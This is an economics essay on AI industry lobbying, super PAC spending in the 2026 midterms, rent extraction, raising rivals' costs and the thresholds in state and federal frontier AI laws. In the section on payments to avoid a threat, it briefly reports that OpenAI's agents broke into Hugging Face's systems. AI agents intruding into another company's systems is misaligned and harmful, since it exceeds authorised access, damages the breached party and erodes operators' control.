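The incumbent has a larger stake than a newcomer because competition reduces the total profit firms can earn. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), where they asked whether a monopolist would pay more than a newcomer for the patent on a rival product. The same reasoning applies to a licence.

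Write the monopolist's profit as π_m and each company's profit under competition as π_d. The monopolist loses π_m − π_d if the newcomer enters, while the newcomer gains π_d. The monopolist therefore has more at stake whenever

π_m > 2π_d

This usually holds, because two competitors could earn as much as a monopolist only by behaving like one. It can fail if the newcomer brings in new customers. Suppose the newcomer's product is so different that each company would earn $90 million. The incumbent then loses $60 million and the newcomer gains $90 million, so the newcomer spends more and usually wins.

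Frontier AI has several leading companies, which weakens the argument in another way. Suppose five developers earn $15 million each, and a sixth entering the market would reduce that to $11 million each. Each incumbent would lose $4 million, much less than the $11 million the newcomer would gain. The incumbents' combined loss of $20 million is larger than the newcomer's gain, but that only matters if they act together.

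### How dominance weakens free-riding

Companies often fail to act together because each is tempted to let the others pay. Stigler noted this problem, called free-riding, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) had already made it central to the study of interest groups. If the five developers decide separately, each compares a dollar of spending with its own $4 million loss. Their combined spending then only equals what one company with $4 million at stake would spend, and they win 27 percent of the time. If they agree on a joint budget, they win 65 percent of the time.

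Olson also saw that a group with one very large member has less trouble funding something that benefits the whole group. Suppose a $100 million campaign would win a rule worth $1 billion to an industry. If 100 equal companies make up the industry, each gains $10 million and none will pay for the campaign alone. A company with 40 percent of the market gains $400 million, so it will pay for the whole campaign if it must, and its smaller competitors will benefit for free.

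Free-riding is usually worse among a dominant company's opponents. In the earlier example, a monopolist with $100 million at stake faced a single newcomer. If it instead faces ten startups that would gain $5 million each and do not coordinate, the startups spend about $0.2 million in total. The monopolist needs to spend only $4.5 million, and its chance of winning rises from 67 to 95 percent. Low political spending is therefore poor evidence that an industry lacks influence, since it may mean that nobody is paying to oppose it.

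### Federal lobbying in 2026

Companies that lobby the American federal government must disclose their spending every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, each spent more on lobbying than ever before, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. The table gives their spending in millions of dollars, with Meta for comparison.

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
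|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | 19.0 |

The second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The first-quarter figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) minus those second-quarter figures. The first-quarter figures for Nvidia and Meta come from Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

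By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had spent more on lobbying than the $3.1 million that Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports for all of 2025. Meta still spent more in nine months than the other three combined. None of these figures measures lobbying about AI safety rules alone. Much of Meta's lobbying concerned matters such as child safety and privacy, and Anthropic's covered defence procurement and health care as well as AI safety standards.

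The companies also define lobbying differently. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the federal lobbying law, while Nvidia uses one from the tax code. The tax definition includes lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the general public, but covers contacts with fewer officials in the federal executive branch. Nvidia's figure could therefore be higher or lower than it would be under the other definition, so its $40,000 lead over Anthropic in the third quarter doesn't show that it spent more on lobbying.

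*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a larger total for that quarter, $7.5 million. The three companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, but that does not explain why the total exceeds the sum of the companies' figures. POGO may also have counted fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. The lower figure is safer because The Verge's independent count of the filings, reported by Exame (2026), came to $5.8 million.

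### Money for the midterm elections

Election spending was many times larger. Most of it came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

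Published totals for each network differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because some count promises, some count donations and others count advertisements. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* uses federal filings to show how much Leading the Future's main committee received, and NDTV Profit gives each network's total spending after the election. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* repeats CNBC's count of independent expenditures, which are money spent for or against candidates without their involvement.

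| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Donations received | $76 million by 14 October, main committee only | More than $80 million by 30 June |
| Total spending, as reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Independent expenditures on federal candidates by 20 October | About $34 million | About $39 million, including allied groups |

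Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments and claimed in April to have raised $125 million, but its filings at the time showed $50 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million, which explains part of the gap between what the group announced and what it received.

The network's spending is also easy to count twice, because $47 million of the $52.2 million that its main committee had paid out by mid-October went to other committees, which could then spend it on advertisements. The post-election figure of $54 million probably also includes overheads and state races, such as the more than $2 million spent on Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida.

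CNBC reports an overall total of $78.5 million, but the four amounts it gives for the two sides, in primaries and in the general election, add up to only $73 million. The primary figures match its statement that 74 percent of the money went to primaries, so the missing $5.5 million probably belongs to the general election.

Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network had raised $80 million. Anthropic had donated $20 million by then and gave another $20 million in July. In September, Scripps News reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, which appears to combine the June total with Anthropic's donations through July. If the June figure was right, the group had raised at least $100 million by September, and Anthropic had supplied at most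 40 percent of it.

### Company money and personal gifts

Most of the money behind Leading the Future came from individuals. According to Stan, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. Brockman gave the same amount before he cancelled his second gift. Those three gifts would account for nearly all of the $76 million the main committee received. This is close to Olson's case of a few large beneficiaries paying for everyone. Many other companies would benefit from light regulation without having contributed.

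Brockman's donation did not come out of OpenAI's budget, so it did not reduce the money the company had for safety. But a large part of his wealth depends on OpenAI, so his interest in the rules that govern it is similar to the company's. He withdrew the second gift after many of OpenAI's employees objected. This suggests that political spending can lose a developer the goodwill of staff who are hard to replace, an effect that Tullock's contest leaves out.

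Anthropic's $40 million is company money. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither of its two gifts could be used to influence the election of any candidate, a limit it had not mentioned when it announced the first gift in February. Many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election advertising until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors.

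The restriction only partly separates Anthropic from the election. A nonprofit of this kind can support candidates as long as elections are not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half its spending. If Anthropic's $40 million pays for public education, it frees other donors' money for campaigns and raises the amount the nonprofit can legally spend on them. An advertisement can also fall between public education and campaigning. Public First Action ran one that praised Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards, without telling them how to vote.

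Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that this gift carried no such limit.

Gifts to advocacy groups are influence spending even when they cannot be used for campaigns. Anthropic's $40 million in such gifts, added to its lobbying, brings its total to about $45.6 million for the first nine months of 2026, eight times its lobbying alone. The equivalent total for OpenAI is at least $3.75 million. It may be higher, since Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among the donors who gave more than $180 million to AI political groups, but that figure combines gifts from companies, executives and investors. On the disclosed figures, Anthropic, which campaigns for stricter rules,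 has spent more of its own money on influence than OpenAI, whose president funds the campaign for lighter ones.

### What the networks got for their money

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8.3 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Micah Lasher beat Bores 39 percent to 35.

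Leading the Future won, though it had spent much less than Public First. In a Tullock contest, Public First's share of the money would have given Bores a 64 percent chance, but one defeat doesn't disprove the formula. The two candidates also differed less than one would guess from the spending, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. For Leading the Future, much of the prize must have been the warning to other legislators that writing an AI law could end their careers.

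Attacks on candidates who favoured regulation seem to have helped Public First Action raise money. The group raised $20 million of its $80 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers credited a backlash against the attacks. That month, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending in 35 elections.

Both networks spent much less in the general election. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. An exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where two committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future had focused on primaries because it thought money there did more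 to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

Of the 48 candidates for Congress backed by Leading the Future, 41 won, with two races not yet called. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. This comparison is weak evidence of which network spent better, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would have won anyway. Spending in a safe seat can still earn some goodwill from the winner.

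Politicians' goodwill towards their backers may also not last. After Leading the Future spent its $2 million on Donalds, he came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal safeguards. Public First's winners include two new members of Congress who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, but some of its winners might also have won without its help.

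Public opinion limited both networks' influence. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. NDTV Profit reported that Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective expected legislators to fear those voters more than the industry's money. Sam Altman seemed to agree in October, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In Peltzman's terms, the public had started to care enough that legislators would lose support by favouring the industry.

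### Why companies spend so little

These sums are small compared with what is at stake, though large compared with spending on an ordinary congressional campaign. In the worked example, the incumbent spends 22 percent of what it could lose. If Anthropic spent the same share, its $45.6 million would imply that only about $205 million was at stake. Infobae reports that the company is seeking a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion. If a regulation changed this value by 0.1 percent, $1.5 billion would be at stake, and the company would spend about $330 million at the same rate.

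*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* compares Nvidia's annual lobbying budget of $4.9 million with the estimated $50 billion in sales it lost because the government would not let it sell its best chips to China. Even if only a tenth of those sales would have been profit, the lobbying budget was about a thousandth of what Nvidia could have gained.

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of cases, contributions had no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. A legislator's party, beliefs and voters explained far more of their voting than contributions did. The researchers concluded that most donors give because they like taking part in politics, much as people give to charity, and that donations are a poor way to buy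 policy.

That conclusion fits the disappointing returns of 2026 but is harder to square with the donors' behavior, since someone who gives $25 million to a group with a single policy aim probably expects more than the satisfaction of taking part. The study also came out seven years before the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way to super PACs. And votes in Congress are the most visible stage of lawmaking, so they wouldn't show whether a company had got a clause removed from a draft.

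Research on lobbying has found larger returns. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz estimated that companies saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for a temporary tax cut on foreign profits, which Congress passed in 2004. The figure is too high as a guide to lobbying in general, because it comes from a successful campaign and counts the whole tax cut as a result of lobbying, although Congress might have passed some of it anyway.

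Karam Kang dealt with both problems in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). She included energy proposals that failed as well as those that passed in the Congress of 2007 and 2008, and estimated how much lobbying spending changed each one's chance of passing. The effect was very small, but the policies were worth so much that companies still earned an average return of more than 130 percent on that spending.

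Tullock's model can include this weak effect. Raise each company's spending to a power r before working out its share, so that company 1's chance becomes

x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

When r is 1, this is the original raffle. When r is close to 0, the outcome hardly depends on money, and each company spends about r/4 of its stake. A developer that spends $45.6 million to protect $1.5 billion is behaving as if r were about 0.12. If its opponent has half as much at stake, the developer spends twice as much as the opponent but wins only about 52 percent of the time.

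The case with ten uncoordinated startups suggests a less comforting explanation for low spending. The dominant company spent little there too, but it won 95 percent of the time. Since total spending is low in both cases, it would help to know whether opponents were spending seriously and, when they weren't, whether the company got the rules it wanted.

Companies may also influence policy in ways that lobbying reports do not cover. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues estimated that 6.3 percent of charitable giving by large American companies might be politically motivated. That would be more than twice what those companies gave through their political committees. AI developers fund academic research and employ policy staff, and only part of this is made public.

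A political fund can influence legislators before anyone spends it, because they may avoid a subject for fear of being attacked. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that built up a large reserve from cryptocurrency companies and used it to punish hostile candidates. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent. But this deterrent works only if legislators fear an attack more than they fear voters, and the results in November probably made that less likely.

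### When AI money funds both sides

The worked example has a single developer facing a newcomer, but in 2026 the largest sums came from people in the AI industry who opposed each other. Public First reported spending more on the elections than Leading the Future. Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action was therefore wrong about the elections when he claimed, according to Infobae, that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

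The two networks sometimes supported opposing parties' candidates for the same seat. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future spent $310,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, during the primaries. A committee that favours stronger safeguards spent nearly $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, and another $740,000 against one of his primary opponents. Spending that cancels out in this way gains the industry as a whole very little, so the combined total overstates the industry's joint influence on issues that divide it.

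The opposition between the two networks also makes simple capture less likely, because each has a reason to expose favours the other receives. It does not show that either network represents the public, since capture can make rules tighter as well as looser. Anthropic's support for regulation therefore deserves as much suspicion as Brockman's support for less regulation.

The contest is also uneven, because a group that wants to stop a bill needs far fewer allies than one that wants to pass it. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. But Leading the Future also wants a bill passed, because only a new federal law can give it one set of national rules. Until one passes, the state laws remain, which suits Public First better.

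Rival developers can still agree on matters that neither network campaigns about. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such an exemption could help companies warn each other about dangerous behaviour by their models or coordinate on other things. Few well-funded groups have a reason to examine the details. Lobbying reports reveal only a little because, according to Exame, a company that lists a bill need not say which parts it supports or opposes.

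### Payments to avoid a threat

A company may also spend on politics to keep what it already has. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), Fred McChesney described rent extraction, in which a politician threatens an industry with a costly rule and drops the threat in return for donations or support. Companies with expensive investments they cannot move, such as a developer that has built a large data centre, are especially exposed.

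Suppose a developer earns $150 million a year and an official threatens an order that would cut this to $50 million. It has $100 million at stake, as it did when a newcomer wanted a licence, so in a Tullock contest it would spend the same amount against an equally determined opponent. Spending figures alone therefore cannot show whether a company was seeking a favour or trying to avoid a loss.

Anthropic had a clear reason to fear the government in 2026. Axios reported that the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on the company in June, and that Anthropic took its models offline and started to negotiate. The government delayed OpenAI's latest model in the same period, and both companies then set lobbying records.

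The timing gives McChesney's account only modest support. Anthropic never spent much more than $1 million a quarter on lobbying in 2025, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Its spending reached $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, well before the June controls, and grew another 26 percent in the second. In the third quarter, when the threat should have had its full effect, it grew only 7 percent. OpenAI's spending rose about 28 percent that quarter, but by then its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it had other reasons to talk to officials.

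Nothing in these reports suggests that an official asked for money in return for lifting the controls. Campaign Legal Center comes closer to alleging this. It says AI companies joined other industries in giving millions of dollars for Trump's inauguration, and it calls his fundraising "an open invitation for corporate bribery". That description does not prove a bargain, and the companies could have donated to seek new favours or to protect themselves from harm.

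How far rent extraction excuses the company that pays depends largely on whether the threatened rule would have helped the public. PYMNTS reported that the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Lobbying against the halt was self-defence if those concerns were exaggerated. But if they were sound, a company that used its influence to end the halt early would have moved policy away from the public interest, even though it only regained what it had before.

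## How compliance costs can protect a dominant developer

A dominant developer can profit from a strict rule even if it has to obey the rule too. If the rule costs its competitors much more, the developer may recover its own compliance spending through higher prices or a larger market share. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Whether it happens in AI depends mostly on which companies a law covers, and the main American laws on frontier AI do not cover small companies.

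### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. A predator loses money first and may never get it back, whereas a company that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once because they cut their output straight away. It profits even if none of them closes. The tactic can also cost the large company almost nothing, as in one of the paper's examples, a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals.

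In their model, one large company sets the price and many small ones follow it. The large company gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost does. That is less likely when customers can easily switch to something else. A rule that bound only American developers might not raise the leaders' prices much if customers could download a foreign model instead.

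The arithmetic is simpler with two companies. Suppose an incumbent and a rival sell the same AI service at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars, where Q is the number of units they sell together. Each chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other is selling. If their unit costs are c₁ and c₂, the incumbent sells

q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3

Its profit is q₁², because at that output the price exceeds its unit cost by q₁ dollars. The table applies the formula to a rule that adds $3 to the incumbent's unit cost.

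| Case | Incumbent's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Price | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $20 | $20 | $46.67 | $711 | $711 |
| Rule costs the rival $12 a unit | $23 | $32 | $51.67 | $822 | $387 |
| Rule exempts the rival | $23 | $20 | $47.67 | $608 | $765 |
| Rule costs both $3 a unit | $23 | $23 | $48.67 | $659 | $659 |

If a rule raises the incumbent's unit cost by Δ₁ and the rival's by Δ₂, the incumbent's output changes by (Δ₂ − 2Δ₁)/3. The incumbent therefore gains only if

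Δ₂ > 2Δ₁

The rival's cost must rise by more than twice as much as the incumbent's. A rule that costs everyone the same amount per unit doesn't meet this condition, and a rule that exempts the rival is even further from meeting it.

The condition stays the same with several leaders. If five leaders each pay $3 more per unit and one newcomer pays $12 more, each leader's profit rises from $131 to $151. The percentage gain is the same as before, but the dollar gain is much smaller, so each leader has less reason to campaign alone for the rule.

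The last row of the table helps in judging a company that campaigns for rules it already follows. If the incumbent had chosen to spend the extra $3 on safety before any law required it, it would have earned $608 while its less careful rival earned $765. A law that made the rival spend $3 too would raise the incumbent's profit to $659. The incumbent would gain at the rival's expense, but only because the rival could no longer get an advantage by spending less on safety.

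Salop and Scheffman also consider tactics that increase demand. If safety rules made customers trust AI enough to pay $3 more per unit, both companies in the last row would earn $711 again.

### Costs that do not depend on size

Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety law is fixed. A developer has to write a safety framework, set up a system for reporting incidents and perhaps hire an auditor, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this costs $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.05 percent for one that earns $20 billion.

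A fixed cost does not change either company's most profitable level of output. As long as both stay in business, the price stays the same and the incumbent pays the cost out of its profit. It gains only if the cost drives the rival out or stops it from entering. In the second row of the table the rival earns $387, so if the rule also imposed a fixed cost of $400 on each company, the rival would do better to close. The incumbent would then have a monopoly and earn $1,082 after paying the fixed cost, more than in any row of the table. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extended the theory to fixed costs, after earlier work had concentrated on costs that vary with output.

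Medium-sized companies can carry a heavier compliance burden than small ones. The economists Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of spending American businesses devote to regulation peaks at workplaces with about 500 employees. One possible reason is that many rules exempt the smallest firms, while the largest can spread the cost. If AI rules follow this pattern, they would be hardest on medium-sized developers that have just become large enough for a rule to apply.

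Stories in the political debate are usually about startups. Fortune's opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) describes PerceptIn, a company whose compliance costs exceeded $344,000 per project, more than double its research and development costs. PerceptIn later went out of business, though compliance costs may not have been the reason, and the frontier AI laws did not cause those costs.

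### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Better evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracks more than 27,000 popular websites. Websites buy services such as advertising and visitor statistics from outside vendors, many of which handle personal data. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share.

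By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, but the effect persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

The effect on mobile apps looks more serious. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, covers 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. The researchers attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Without counting gains in privacy, they estimated that users would in the long run lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

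Opponents of AI regulation cite these findings as a warning, as in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*. But the GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, with few exemptions, whereas the frontier AI laws are closer to the third row of the table, where the rival pays nothing.

The vendor study is still relevant to AI because it shows customers reacting to a law. No rule required websites to drop small vendors. A bank choosing an AI supplier might similarly prefer one that has passed an official audit, and a startup exempt from the law would then have to pay for an audit anyway or lose the bank's business.

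### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly the same structure. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so the heavier duties can apply to a laboratory with few sales of its own if a large company owns it.

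| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection; a published safety framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | A published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports |
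| Illinois SB 315 | The same two thresholds | Similar duties, plus registration with the state and a yearly outside audit for large developers |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No threshold, because developers choose whether to take part | None for developers; the laws set standards for outside assessors and auditors |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; above the line, also risk evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity |

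Summaries of the laws differ on computing costs and audits. Skadden reports that New York's law also requires more than $100 million in computing costs. That test was in the original act, but Davis Wright Tremaine describes the version New York overhauled in 2026 as matching the other two states' laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require outside audits, while PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* says New York requires a single audit once a developer is large enough.

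SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, instead has a state agency oversee independent verification organisations that assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits, which would have been worth most to companies that faced such lawsuits and could easily pay for certification. The senator's summary of the signed law doesn't mention this defence.

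Official estimates give little indication of what any of this costs a frontier developer. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 estimated costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules and reimbursing the members of an expert panel. In Europe, Andrea Renda and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021) estimated that a company without a system for managing the quality of its AI products would need between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. But that estimate is for companies selling AI for high-risk uses such as hiring, and it predates the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google pays.

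The penalties are small relative to the leading developers' revenue. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that a company violating SB 315 can owe up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes.

### Whom the thresholds protect

The computing threshold exempts ordinary startups from the frontier laws. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A startup that trains smaller models, or builds a product on someone else's model, has no duties under these laws unless it modifies a large model so heavily that it becomes a frontier developer.

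*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that state AI bills, including some in California and New York, burden even small developers with no ties to those states. The firm invests in AI startups, and its founders are two of the largest donors to the campaign against such laws. The argument may well hold for state laws on hiring tools or chatbots, which often apply to small companies, but it is a weak objection to laws that cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

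A developer that crosses the computing threshold but has less than $500 million in annual revenue gets an advantage from the laws, because its duties are lighter than the leaders'. It loses that advantage all at once when it crosses the revenue line. Suppose the heavier duties cost $10 million a year and the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. If its revenue were $495 million, it would need almost $55 million in additional sales to be as well off as if it had stayed just under the line. It might put off some sales until the next calendar year. It might also sell itself to a leader, which already has a compliance department and would have little extra work to do, so a law meant to spare smaller developers could encourage mergers.

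The revenue test also misses some developers that could be dangerous, because a company with rich investors can train a very powerful model before it has sold anything. Anthropic's policy framework would close this gap by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This makes sense as safety policy, because risk depends on what a model can do rather than on how much its developer earns. But the research test would also put the full set of duties on well-funded newcomers, the companies most likely to challenge Anthropic, so the test alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic wanted safety or protection from competitors.

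The American laws apply the same thresholds to open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, as to other developers. An independent company that gives its models away may earn too little to reach the $500 million threshold, but a laboratory owned by a large corporation, such as Meta's, does not fall below it. The EU excuses many open-weight developers from some documentation, but not if their model is classed as a systemic risk, as models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally are.

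The type of duty matters more to open-weight developers than its cost. They cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a developer that offers its model only through its own servers can fix a fault or withdraw the model after release. A rule that lets a government halt a model after release is therefore of little use against open weights, and a government that wanted equal control over them would have to require approval before release. That requirement would fall hardest on open-weight developers, though their inability to recall a model is also a reasonable argument for imposing it.

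### Which laws the developers supported

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required audits and imposed large penalties. Anthropic said only that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. This record doesn't fit the view that leading developers use regulation mainly to keep out newcomers, since they would then support rules that bind newcomers and oppose rules that exempt them.

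SB 53 followed a year later. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), and its co-founder Jack Clark applauded the signing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not endorse it. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, both companies welcomed it and asked for a federal law. By 2026 both supported Illinois' SB 315, which passed the House unanimously and which only five senators voted against.

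Lobbying over EU rules also fits poorly with the theory that leading developers use regulation to hold back challengers. As the theory predicts, two challengers, the French startup Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, lobbied in 2023 against strict rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. But OpenAI, a leading developer, had also lobbied for lighter treatment. When the EU published its code of practice in 2025, Mistral signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

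Audits offer a more specific test because, of all the duties in these laws, a yearly audit comes closest to a fixed cost that a leader can absorb and a medium-sized competitor cannot. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, the July 2025 version of the bill would have required one from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law left it out. If developers asked for the removal, they gave up protection from competitors to save money. Illinois later adopted an audit requirement with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, over the objections of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. PYMNTS reports that TechNet thought the state was asking private companies to make subjective judgements about safety without clear national standards.

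OpenAI and Anthropic may have backed the Illinois audit because they already pay outside organisations to test their models. The audit would then add little to their costs, while a large competitor that had done less testing would have to catch up. This would be the levelling described in the last row of the table, unless the competitor's costs rose much more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's had. The two companies may also have hoped that a moderate law would prevent a harsher one.

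### Federal pre-emption

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring anything more, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force.

Most federal attempts in 2025 and 2026 aimed to limit what states could require of AI developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would have blocked these laws for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state legislators signed a letter opposing that proposal. The White House had already helped stop a Republican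 bill in Utah that used the same thresholds as California's law.

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that use AI rather than build it.

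The industry's case for pre-emption relies heavily on the cost to small businesses. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a conference in December that inconsistent state rules could be especially expensive for them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His examples included conflicting rules on checking users' ages, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would keep state protections for minors. The state duties it would block include those in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which small companies don't have to meet, so most of the relief would go to the largest developers.

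CCIA also claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure is not an estimate of compliance costs.

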